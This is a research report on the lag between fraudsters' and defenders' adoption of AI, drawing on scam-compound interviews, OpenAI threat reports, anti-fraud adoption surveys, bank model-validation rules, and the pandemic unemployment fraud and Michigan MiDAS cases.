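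Having to change methods that already make money also discourages fraudsters from adopting AI. Stolen scripts are cheap and familiar, as is forced labor in the scam compounds.

### What the forums miss

Organized scam compounds barely appear in this evidence, but their workers were using AI too. Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said ChatGPT was already part of their daily work. During 2024, language models became the compounds' main tool for producing text. Fewer than 35% of these insiders reported newer practices, such as AI-generated greetings, shared prompt libraries, or one worker using AI to keep up several chats at once.

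Managers in the compounds told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government, whereas forum users often recommended China's DeepSeek for its weaker safeguards. AI was already routine in the compounds in early 2025, when the forums alone would have suggested that criminals were still experimenting. The researchers found the 34 insiders through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they are not a random sample, but their unanimous answers make it unlikely that the compounds were still experimenting.

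Two OpenAI reports support the interviews. *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that offered high pay for trivial tasks and generated its recruitment messages in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. *Scam operations* (2025) covers other networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

The most detailed case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The company banned a network that was probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds. Its members ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as police officers demanding fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to create images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. They also used it for office work, including records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. The scammers'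 messages suggest they contacted hundreds of targets, but OpenAI could not establish the total losses.

The scammers and other users whom OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the cases showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" (WPTV, *Evolution not revolution*). In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), targeted social media advertising appears to have driven much of the response to one dating scam. OpenAI has an interest both in catching criminals and in playing down how much its product helps them. It also sees only its own users and detects only some of the scammers among them, so its reports establish that scammers use ChatGPT, but not how many do or when they started.

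Bacon (2026) reports in *AI is giving hackers an edge* that the FBI put Americans' losses to AI-related crime in 2025 at more than $893 million, but a yearly total cannot show how long criminals took to adopt the tools either.

The evidence also leaves out private channels. Dupont and colleagues drew their sample entirely from forums, although the security company that supplied their data was monitoring more than 87,000 Telegram channels in late 2025. They add that experienced criminals may keep their best methods to themselves, and that some posters are undercover analysts.

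If AI were transforming cybercrime out of sight, Hughes and colleagues would expect guides and spin-off products to appear on the open forums, as they did with earlier innovations. This argument works well for specialist tools but badly for scammers who simply open ChatGPT, because they have nothing to resell. Hughes and colleagues themselves saw people ask for custom bots and get told to use mainstream companies' products instead.

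Discussion of a method can decline because the method works. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that users stopped asking because the methods had started to work.

### Estimates of attacker lag

Together, these sources give rough ranges for the lag, most of them measured from ChatGPT's release. That starting point overstates the lag for anything the first ChatGPT couldn't do, such as hold a live phone call. Coding is the exception, because the relevant models came out around the time forum users adopted them.

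| Use of AI | Best evidence of timing | Attacker lag |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk text for websites and bots | Forum discussion surged soon after ChatGPT's release | Probably under 1 year |
| Messages and translation in long scams | Main text tool in compounds during 2024 | About 1 to 2 years, possibly less |
| General coding | Mass adoption from January 2026, alongside industry | Months |
| Forged documents and faces | Face-swapping routine by late 2024 or 2025; forged passports in a 2026 case | Roughly 1 to 3 years, poorly dated |
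| Attacks on bank accounts | First Dread mention after 18 months; AI caller on sale after 29 | At least 1.5 to 2.5 years; routine use not shown |
| Cash-out and laundering | First Dread mention after 27 months; almost no discussion of AI agents for it through 2025 | More than 3 years; still not routine |

The estimate for scam messages is the most useful, but it is probably an upper bound because nobody asked compound workers about AI before late 2024, and they may have adopted it well before then. The figures for banks and laundering are weaker because AI use is inferred from talk about it.

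These lags can shorten the attack window considerably. In the worked example, the bank took 21 months to deploy its defense and lost $36 million to fraudsters who took three. If the fraudsters had taken 12 months, the window would have lasted nine months and cost $18 million, and if they had taken 24, the bank would have been ready before them. But this arithmetic treats fraudsters as one group, and a single competent gang can do a lot of damage before the rest adopt AI. The 2026 coding evidence also makes it risky for a bank to count on fraudsters being delayed by two years again.

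### Cash-out may be the tighter limit

Fraudsters profit from persuading a victim only if they can keep the money. Suppose a gang's mule accounts can handle $1 million a month before banks close them, and its victims already send that much. If AI doubles the number of people it persuades, the gang earns little more until it finds more accounts.

Several findings suggest that AI has helped less with laundering and cashing out than with other stages of fraud. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that laundering and faking transactions were too important to automate. Hughes and colleagues list cashing out among the tedious tasks that criminals struggle to automate and that keep many schemes small. On Dread, posts about laundering draw a median of four comments, more than posts about any other stage. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest this may be because each case depends on its own mix of countries,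 funds and conversion methods, and mistakes can lose the money or leave a trail. They note that it may also be because a small community is in the habit of replying.

Launderers are also a fairly separate group. Only 259 accounts were active in both the bank-targeting and laundering communities, compared with about 890 expected by chance, so few people could carry a new technique from one group to the other.

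The cash-out limit isn't absolute. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Cash-out probably constrains fraud less where victims can send cryptocurrency directly than where the money has to pass through banks.

AI could also loosen the limit indirectly. A gang that can pass identity checks with forged documents and faces can open more accounts to receive stolen money, even if people still do all the laundering. Forum users already discuss using AI to get past such checks, often to set up fake social media profiles. If they learn to do this reliably at banks, delays in upgrading the checks at account opening could lead to larger losses than delays in upgrading scam warnings, because each new mule account lets a gang receive money from victims it can already persuade.

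## Surveys of anti-fraud AI adoption in banks and governments

The length of an attack window depends on the adoption lags of both fraudsters and defenders. Surveys provide the broadest evidence on defenders, but they measure lag only indirectly. They count the organizations that report using AI against fraud, and rarely record when an organization started or whether the tool works. Reported adoption ranges from 25% to 96%, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents.

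### The ACFE and SAS series

The longest series of surveys comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body with more than 95,000 members, and SAS, which sells fraud-detection software. They have surveyed ACFE members four times about the techniques their organizations use to look for fraud in data. The share of organizations using AI or machine learning was 13% in the first edition (ACFE, 2019) and 25% in the *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (ACFE and SAS, 2026).

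| Edition | Using AI or machine learning | Planning to adopt it within two years | Share if every plan came true | Share in the next edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13% | 25% | 38% | 17% |
| 2022 | 17% | 26% | 43% | 18% |
| 2024 | 18% | 32% | 50% | 25% |
| 2026 | 25% | 28% | 53% | Not yet available |

Members answered the 2024 survey in October 2023 and the 2026 survey in October 2025. The 18% figure therefore dates from 11 months after ChatGPT's release, and the 25% figure is more than a year old.

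In every edition, far more organizations planned to adopt AI than did so. The 2019 plans implied that 38% would be using AI within two years, but three years later only 17% were. ACFE and SAS's *2024 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2024) projected that half of all organizations would be using it by 2026, but only a quarter were. Overall, organizations achieved about 16% of the increase they planned in 2019, 4% of that planned in 2022 and 22% of that planned in 2024. If they fulfill their 2026 plans at the highest of these rates, about 31% will be using AI in late 2027.

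SAS's announcement of the 2024 results, *8 in 10 fraud fighters expect to deploy generative AI by 2025*, acknowledges that adoption "consistently lags expectations". But each edition has different respondents, so the series can't show what happened to any one organization's plan. Respondents also may not decide what their organization adopts. Only 21% of them in 2026 were senior managers, and an examiner who has asked for a new tool may well expect to get it.

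Forecasts for generative AI were off by much more. In October 2023, 83% of respondents expected their organizations to adopt it against fraud within two years. Two years later, 16% had done so, and another 58% planned to at some point. Of the organizations using it, 49% used it to detect phishing and scams, or about 8% of all organizations. Nearly as many used it to write reports.

Language models became the scam compounds' main tool for text during 2024, so fraudsters there adopted generative AI before most of these organizations did. But a bank doesn't need generative AI to stop a scam written with its help, because the bank's older transaction scoring may flag the payment however the messages were drafted. And a bank that bought a chatbot for its report writers would count as an adopter without being any better protected against fraud.

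Only 7% of respondents to the 2026 survey rated their organization as more than moderately prepared for AI-powered fraud, and 83% called budgets a major or moderate obstacle to new anti-fraud technology. Just 6% felt completely confident that they could explain how AI models make anti-fraud decisions.

The last figure probably overstates the problem, because three-quarters of the organizations had no such models in their fraud analysis. If their staff answered the question too, many of them had nothing to explain. SAS also treats the finding that 18% of organizations test their AI models for bias as a failure of governance, but this figure may be misleading for the same reason. If it is a share of all organizations, and only 25% use AI, then most of those using AI may be testing for bias.

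### How far to trust the series

ACFE sent the 2026 survey to 77,392 members and got 713 usable replies, a response rate of 0.9%. The 2024 edition got 1,187 replies from 80,426 invitations, or 1.5%. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce the one-point rise between the 2022 and 2024 editions, but it is unlikely to explain the seven-point rise that followed. Nonresponse is a bigger concern, because people who complete a 30-question survey about technology may well work in places that use more of it. If so, even 25% is too high.

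The mix of respondents also seems to have shifted. Between the last two editions, the share of organizations using any data analysis against fraud fell from 91% to 82%, and the share using exception reporting, which flags transactions that depart from the normal pattern, fell from 57% to 51%. A change in respondents seems a likelier explanation than organizations abandoning these basic techniques in two years. The share of respondents from government, regulatory and law enforcement agencies rose from 19% to 25%, which could partly explain the declines. If the newer sample is less technical, the true growth in AI use was probably more than seven points.

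By contrast, a broader use of the term "AI" would raise reported adoption. Respondents named ChatGPT among the programs they most often use for AI and machine learning. An examiner who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot can answer yes to the same question as a bank that scores every payment with its own model.

SAS has an obvious interest in the results. In *Study*, its announcement of the 2026 edition, a SAS executive says that "Cybercriminals don't have governance committees" and warns about the consequences of each quarter spent evaluating a technology. In its 2024 announcement, SAS attributed the slow uptake partly to the difficulty of running AI at scale and recommended its own platform as the answer. This interest is a good reason to discount the opinion questions, such as how prepared an organization feels. The count of AI users is harder to slant, and SAS has now reported three cases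 in which adoption fell short of plans it had promoted.

The kind of fraud respondents work on matters more for the question of AI-enabled fraud. They most often use data analysis to monitor outgoing payments (43%) and purchasing (39%), where the culprit is often an employee or a supplier. Only 27% use it to monitor for identity theft and account takeover. Much of the series therefore measures how quickly organizations modernize their defenses against fraud such as padded invoices, which benefits less from voice clones and scam conversations.

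### Banks and agencies within the sample

In the 2026 survey, 23% of respondents came from banking and financial services and 26% from government and public administration. The two reports give AI use only for all sectors combined, and an online dashboard provides the breakdown by industry. For the 2024 edition, PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance fraud fighters are planning to accelerate adoption of AI tools* (2024) puts AI use at 24% among insurers, compared with 18% overall.

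The pooled figure loosely limits the possible rate of AI use among banks. If 90% of the respondents in banking and financial services used AI, as one vendor survey reports for financial institutions, only about 6% of the other respondents could be using it for the total to be 25%. That is unlikely given the insurers' 24% two years earlier. If half of the banking group used AI, the rate among the other respondents would be about 18%, which is plausible.

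Banks' use of other technologies gives a rough idea of how far ahead they are in AI. In the 2024 edition, 51% of respondents in banking and financial services used physical biometrics such as fingerprint or face recognition, compared with 40% overall. For robotics, which here mostly means software that automates repetitive tasks, the figures were 33% and 20%. If their lead in AI were proportionally similar, between 32% and 41% of them would have been using it in late 2025. This is a guess by analogy, and the true figure could easily be higher because banks have long used machine learning against card fraud.

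There is no similar way to estimate AI use among the government respondents. They include police and regulators who investigate other people's losses, as well as agencies that pay out their own money.

### What regulators find in financial firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British financial firms, run a separate series of surveys on AI. In the October 2026 edition, 86% of firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators received responses from 196 firms and cautioned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparisons between years.

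British financial firms have kept to their plans much better than ACFE's members. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* gives the figures. In 2022, another 14% of firms planned to adopt AI within three years, which would have brought the total to 72%. The 2024 survey found 75%. Another 10% planned to adopt it at that point, which would have brought the total to 85% by 2027, and the 2026 survey found 86%.

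This contrast arises because a firm fulfills a plan to "use AI" when any department starts using any AI system, even a coding assistant, while the plan that ACFE asks about requires one particular team to get a tool running on its own data. The regulators' series shows that financial firms are quick to adopt AI somewhere, but the 86% figure does not measure their fraud defenses. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of the systems that firms reported. In the 2024 survey, however, firms ranked combating money laundering and fraud among the areas where AI brought the most benefit.

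In the newest edition, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, but mostly to support people's decisions. Only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% had or planned agents for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

Firms have good reasons for this caution, but it can keep responses slow even after the AI is installed. A bank whose alerts wait for staff still counts as an adopter in every survey.

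### Public bodies

The surveys of senior officials in public bodies report higher use than ACFE does. Civil Service World's *Data, trust and accountability* reports that 40% of UK public bodies use AI to tackle fraud, compared with more than half globally. It also reports that 98% expect to do so within two years. In the United States, StateScoop covers a SAS study in which 97% of respondents expected to use generative AI against fraud within two years.

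The experience of ACFE's members suggests that both expectations deserve skepticism. Of the 83% who in 2023 expected to adopt generative AI, fewer than one in five had done so two years later, if the two samples are comparable. For UK public bodies to reach 98%, AI use would have to rise by 58 percentage points in two years, more than eight times the largest two-year rise among ACFE's members.

The 40% figure is more useful, but it covers public bodies in general, counting a tax authority with its own data scientists the same as a small grant-making agency. It may be a poor estimate of adoption among the agencies most at risk from false claims, which are those that pay many strangers quickly. It also doesn't distinguish between agencies that use AI to check claims before payment and those that use it to look for errors afterwards.

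### Why vendor surveys report higher use

Surveys by companies that sell to banks report much higher figures than ACFE's. Feedzai, which sells AI for fraud detection, found that 90% of financial institutions were using AI against fraud, according to ITPro's *AI-powered banking fraud on the rise*. Finastra, which makes banking software, found that 71% were running or piloting AI for risk management and fraud detection, according to Computer Weekly. Academic research also gives figures well above ACFE's, with Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reporting 58% for fraud detection. The highest figure, 96%, comes from PYMNTS's *Banks Narrow Fraud Technology Divide but Deliver Uneven Results* (2026), a survey by the research arm of a payments news site.

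| Source | Who answered | What counted as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACFE and SAS | Fraud examiners in all sectors | AI or machine learning in anti-fraud data analysis | 25% |
| Civil Service World | Senior officials in UK public bodies | AI to tackle fraud | 40% |
| Cambridge Judge Business School | Financial firms worldwide | AI for fraud detection, including pilots | 58% |
| Computer Weekly (Finastra) | Senior executives at large financial firms | AI for risk management and fraud detection, including pilots | 71% |
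| DIGIT (Bank of England and FCA) | UK financial firms | Any use of AI | 86% |
| ITPro (Feedzai) | Financial institutions | AI to detect fraud | 90% |
| PYMNTS | US financial institutions | AI, in a survey of fraud technology | 96% |

Much of the spread in reported adoption rates comes from differences in who responds. Half of ACFE's respondents work outside both finance and government, in places such as hospitals and factories that handle few payments from strangers. Finastra surveyed more than 1,500 senior executives at large financial firms, who have the budgets to buy AI and are probably somewhat reluctant to admit they haven't bought it. Executives may also know that their company has bought a system but not that the fraud team is still waiting to connect it.

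The Cambridge and Finastra surveys also count pilots as adoption, which raises their figures further. A bank whose pilot covers 2% of transactions counts as an adopter, though the other 98% are as exposed as before. Finastra also combines fraud detection with risk management, so a bank that uses AI only to judge credit risk could presumably answer yes.

Adoption dates also depend on what respondents count as AI. Two-thirds of the institutions in Feedzai's survey had integrated AI within the past two years, yet most of the largest card issuers were already running neural networks in the 1990s. The survey may have reached other kinds of institution, but many respondents probably counted only newer tools, not the scoring models they had used for decades. Counting those models would put the same bank's adoption some 25 years earlier.

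Commercial interest could bias the numbers in either direction. A vendor can tell a bank that nearly all its competitors have bought AI, which Feedzai's 90% would support, or that the whole industry is dangerously behind, which SAS's 7% preparedness figure would support. The choice of questions and respondents is enough to produce either result without inventing data.

Most banks probably now use some AI against fraud, but probably far fewer have updated their defenses at every point where generative AI helps an attacker. None of the surveys covered here directly measures how many have done so. Estimating an attack window would require asking each bank when its defense against a specific threat, such as a fabricated selfie video at account opening, first covered all customers.

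### Large and small banks

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that larger UK firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Nearly nine in ten banks in Feedzai's survey named data management as their biggest hurdle, and smaller institutions struggled with it most.

American regional banks, community banks and credit unions appear to be catching up with large banks in using AI against fraud, according to survey findings from PYMNTS in October 2026. Every institution it surveyed used behavioral analytics, which looks for departures from a customer's usual habits.

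A small bank can catch up quickly by buying a finished product, and buying has become more common among British firms. Outside suppliers provided 17% of the AI systems in the Bank of England and FCA's 2022 survey, a third in 2024 and 39% in 2026.

But institutions with similar tools have had different results. PYMNTS describes their losses as uneven, and large banks and fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services) reported sharply different changes in losses. Institutions may have different customers or use the same software with different skill. Fraudsters may also have moved toward the institutions that looked weakest. Whether an institution has a given type of tool now seems to predict its losses rather poorly, which weakens the simplest form of the adoption-lag argument.

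### Whether anti-fraud teams are unusually slow

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. ACFE's 25% is almost the same as the national figure and dates from more than a year earlier. Anti-fraud teams therefore appear to be no slower to adopt AI than US businesses overall.

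Two differences between the surveys affect the comparison in opposite directions. About four in five of ACFE's respondents work for organizations with at least 100 employees, which ought to be ahead of the mostly small businesses in the Census figures. But the Census figures count a business as a user if AI helps with any part of its work, while ACFE's figure counts only AI used in a single function. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so the match at 25% may be partly a coincidence.

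It would be better to compare fraud teams with other departments of the same firms, and the Cambridge survey comes closest to doing this. It found that 58% of respondents were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, compared with 79% for process automation, 75% for software engineering and 74% for customer support. This gap doesn't by itself show neglect, because some of these firms may have little fraud to detect, and a wrongly blocked payment does more harm than a coding assistant's mistake. Executives in Finastra's survey put fraud detection and risk management level with data analysis at the top of their list, which suggests that the gap is smaller at large firms, or that it disappears when risk management is counted with fraud detection.

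## Records of what slows adoption: procurement, compliance review and legacy systems

Contracts, court files, audits and supervisors' guidance show some of what the surveys leave out, such as how long a defense took to install and what delayed it. These records reveal much more about governments than about banks, because a state's contracts and failures often end up in court, while a bank that takes two years to install a scam detector has little reason to disclose the delay.

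### From business case to working detector

Suppose a bank suspects that fraudsters are opening accounts with fabricated selfie videos, and wants to buy a deepfake detector. The fraud team first has to make a business case by estimating how much money the detector would save. The saving is hard to estimate because an account in an invented person's name looks like any other until somebody reports the money that passed through it.

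The bank then investigates the vendor. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), an American bank lobby, describes the federal guidance on outside suppliers as a "life cycle" that includes planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. For a detector, due diligence would include asking where the vendor stores customers' facial data and what happens to account openings when its service goes down.

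After the bank picks a product, staff who had no part in the choice test it in a stage called model validation. Engineers connect it to the account-opening system. The fraud team then tunes it by choosing the score at which it raises an alert, and trains people to handle the alerts. Some of this work can overlap, but a bank may not want to pay for integration before the product passes validation.

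| Stage | Duration | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | No figure | |
| Vendor due diligence and contract | No figure | Consumer Bankers Association lists the steps without times |
| Model validation | Up to 9 months | A bank lobby's estimate |
| Connection to the bank's systems | 30 to 60 days | A vendor's estimate for neural networks against card fraud in the 1990s |
| Tuning and staff training | No separate figure | Jagtiani and colleagues propose 90 days for a whole installation program |

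None of these durations comes from an auditor or independent researcher. The nine-month figure comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and was asking the Trump administration for lighter rules at the time. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025), the institute argued that existing review rules, when supervisors apply them to generative or adaptive AI, had delayed new or updated tools by "up to" nine months. Nine months is therefore the longest delay it claimed, not the usual one, and the figure isn't specific to fraud tools.

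In the worked example, the bank has an adoption lag of 21 months. Validation would take nine of those months and installation two, leaving 10 for everything else, including any wait for a good detector to go on sale. That is believable for a cautious bank, but it is still an assumption.

### What SR 11-7 asked banks to do

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the rules behind the nine-month complaint as joint guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April 2026.

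The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A detector that scores videos and a system that scores payments both fit this definition.

Under the guidance, banks were to document each model's purpose, theory, data and limitations. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), adds that someone unfamiliar with the model should be able to tell from the documents how it operates. People with no stake in the model then had to validate it, and they needed enough standing in the bank to get it changed or rejected. The same applied to models a bank bought. After launch, the bank had to keep comparing the model's output with actual outcomes, review the model at least once a year, and validate any material change.

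Banks have applied model validation to fraud models. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) lists fraud detection alongside credit risk and capital planning as areas where validation matters. In the survey behind Deloitte's *The State of Financial Crime Model Risk Management*, banks that validate their financial crime models had almost nine fraud models each on average. A team that reviews each of them once a year starts a review about every six weeks, not counting reviews of newly bought models.

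Fraud models are also hard to validate. In the same survey, 57% of banks said measuring performance was one of their main problems. A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but a bank may never hear about a scam its model missed. It also may not find out whether a payment it blocked was legitimate.

The requirement to validate material changes is probably the most troublesome for deepfake detection, because a vendor has to retrain its detector as new generators come out, and each retrained version could count as a material change. KPMG, which advises banks on such reviews, argues that traditional timelines can make model review a bottleneck when AI needs frequent retraining. If so, validation adds to the lag each time fraudsters get a new tool, which is the pattern that made losses permanent in the worked example.

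But the guidance was less rigid than complaints about it suggest. A bank that couldn't validate a model before first use, for instance because it had too little data, could still use it if it documented the gap and added other controls. The OCC considered this "particularly applicable to new models". For example, a bank could have used an unvalidated detector to choose which new customers to call, while leaving every decision to staff.

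Much of the delay may therefore come from how banks and their examiners read the guidance. The Bank Policy Institute complained that examiners sometimes apply outdated expectations. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, which suggests that some people had thought it did. The Consumer Bankers Association also wants fewer barriers to AI, but it called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation that needed clarifying.

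### False alarms and blocked customers

Validation and tuning take time partly because a fraud detector that is right about almost every payment can still be wrong about most of the payments it flags. This could happen, for example, at a hypothetical bank that handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent.

| Detector setting | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Honest flags per fraud caught |
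|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of fraud, flags 1% of honest payments | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| Catches 70%, flags 0.1% | 70 | about 1,000 | 14 |
| Catches 40%, flags 0.01% | 40 | about 100 | 2.5 |

If each flag takes an employee ten minutes, the first setting needs about 210 full-time reviewers and the second about 22. A bank that installs the detector on the first setting without hiring anyone will build up a queue of honest customers who can't use their money, so its response latency will grow even though its adoption lag has shrunk. Even Mellon's neural network, a great improvement, needed about 30 calls to cardholders for each fraud it found.

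RMA, an association of bank risk managers, considers the failure of a fraud model critical because of the scale at which machine learning operates. A badly tuned model makes the same mistake with every customer who fits the pattern, while a careless investigator mishandles a few dozen cases.

Banks also face legal risk whichever way they err. In a letter to regulators, the Bank Policy Institute (2025) complained that a bank that holds a customer's money risks liability for unfair or abusive practices, while one that doesn't may be blamed for weak controls. It cites a 2022 federal order against Wells Fargo, which it describes as a penalty for practices aimed at blocking fraudulent deposits. The letter gives the banks' side. Even if Wells Fargo meant to stop fraud, the penalty may have been a fair response to the number of honest customers who lost access to their accounts.

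The letter also argues that banks lack clear authority to pause suspicious incoming electronic payments. If so, a receiving bank with an excellent detector could still hesitate to act on its results, and faster procurement would not remove that hesitation.

### How long a state takes to replace old software

By 2010, Michigan's unemployment agency was running a 30-year-old mainframe and owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Around this time, the state's auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and that it had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

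The state hired the consulting firm CSG to help draft the tender, and CSG took on the project office around February 2010. The software contract followed on August 29, 2011, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020). The new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013.

| Stage | Dates | Duration |
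|---|---|---|
| Project office to software contract | February 2010 to August 2011 | About 18 months |
| Contract to launch | August 2011 to October 2013 | About 26 months |
| Total | | About 44 months |

The agency reported that MiDAS was finished on time and under budget, at about $44.4 million (Charette, 2018, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*). Even on schedule, the purchase took nearly four years. It covered the whole benefits system, so a single identity check should take less time. The four years include any security approval the software needed, so they don't show how long that stage took.

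In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency called the technology it had launched in 2013 "antiquated". It had already signed a contract with Deloitte for a replacement, which it hoped to have running by 2025.

Other states were further behind. At the end of 2021, 32 of the 53 states and territories still used legacy systems for unemployment benefits or the taxes that fund them, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported the GAO's count and added that some of the technology was nearly 50 years old.

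Money for upgrades depends on both federal and state budgets. By July 2023 the Labor Department had allocated about $1.4 billion to states for purposes that included preventing, detecting and recovering fraudulent payments. A month earlier, a deal over the federal debt ceiling had cut hundreds of millions of dollars of assistance. Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023) reports GAO's warning that the cut would hurt future efforts. An agency can't easily commit to a software project that takes several years when its funding may be cut partway through.

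Data matching also depends on other agencies. As the false-claim cases showed, the federal department could not make states use the shared databases, so a state could have modern software and still lack the record needed to detect a duplicate claim.

### The pandemic as a test of legacy systems

The fraud against these agencies in 2020 and 2021 is the largest case of criminals exploiting slow public institutions, and it happened before generative AI was very useful. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid in that period.

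GAO reached the estimate by examining a sample of payments, matching them against federal databases and extrapolating to the whole program. The Labor Department objected that the method probably overstated the fraud, and GAO disagreed. An earlier GAO estimate of just over $60 billion applied the low end of the department's 2021 fraud rate for the regular program to all benefits, and GAO advised caution about it. The true figure is uncertain by tens of billions of dollars.

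By May 2023, states had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments, about 4% to 5% of GAO's estimate, and had recovered $1.2 billion, about 1%. Adopting defenses late was therefore of very little use to them. A bank can sometimes freeze a bad payment if it spots it within hours, but a state that upgrades its checks a year later can only protect future claims.

Legacy systems seem to have contributed to the surge. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee named them as a main reason for it and said that some of the states' weaknesses were widely known before the pandemic (MeriTalk). GAO had made 26 recommendations to the Labor Department on unemployment insurance since 2018, and 16 were still not fully implemented when GAO published the larger estimate.

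The obvious rival explanation is policy. Congress wanted money to reach people fast, and it let claimants certify their own eligibility. New claims reached a million a day at times, when states lacked the staff to look at them properly. The newest software in the world would have paid a real person who lied about losing a job, if the law told it to take that person's word. Stolen identities are a different matter, because an identity check or a comparison with other states' claims could have caught many of them. In the committee's 45 cases, 35 involved stolen identities, which suggests that better systems could have prevented a good part of the loss. (Those are cases that investigators cracked, though, and they may not resemble the rest.)

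Michigan's experience suggests that old computers are not the only problem. Its system was only seven years old in 2020, yet the state paid an estimated $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible, according to Bridge Michigan's account of a state audit. That total includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. The audit also found that the agency had recognized the need to reconfigure its system but had not followed through.

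The case meets three conditions of the test set out at the start: attackers were ready first, at least a partial defense existed, and the states were the ones able to deploy it. The comparison is still missing, because GAO's estimate is national and can't show whether the 32 states and territories with legacy systems lost a larger share than the other 21. It is reasonable to conclude that slow adoption made the losses much worse, but without that comparison nobody can estimate what share of them it caused.

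Prevention looks cheap relative to the losses. The $1.4 billion in grants equals 1.4% of GAO's lower estimate of the fraud, so if states had received the same amount before the pandemic, preventing that share of the fraud would have covered the cost. But states can also spend such money badly.

### Michigan's false accusations

MiDAS was meant to catch fraud, and it seemed very good at it. Charette reports that the number of people under suspicion rose fivefold, and that income from the findings and fines increased the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year. The agency also planned to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

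The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed logic trees. When a claimant's record didn't match an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Failing to answer within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, led to a finding of fraud. So did certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional. A fraud finding meant that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency, but MiDAS had no means of judging intent. It then issued the notices, added penalties of up to four times the overpayment, and went on to seize tax refunds and wages.

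The system's own arithmetic created some of the discrepancies. *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier opinion from the same court, describes an "income-spreading" formula that averaged a person's earnings over a quarter. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and truthfully claim benefits for the other seven. The formula would spread the earnings at $500 a week, so the worker would appear to have hidden $500 in every week of unemployment.

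Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, collected benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, when she no longer had any reason to look at it. A year later the system found her guilty of fraud for not replying and billed her for $34,475, of which $28,380 was penalty. (She admitted to deleting some of the agency's emails.)

Accounts of the case often give a single error rate of 93%, but the state's reviews produced several rates for different sets of cases.

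| Fraud findings | Cases | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of automated cases that the state reviewed | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases that the algorithm decided alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% rate covers only the first batch reviewed, out of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The state then began reviewing about 28,000 others and reversed 47.5% of those it had finished by May 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency). The Wisconsin Law Review applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would make about 56,000 of them wrong, yet it puts the number of people wrongly accused at 40,000. Charette's figures for the complete review give about 44,000 wrong findings out of 62,784, or 70%. The number of people is lower because some had several cases against them.

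These rates are the share of accusations that were wrong, not the share of claimants whom the system accused. A claimant could be wrongly accused and still not be owed the money. Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake.

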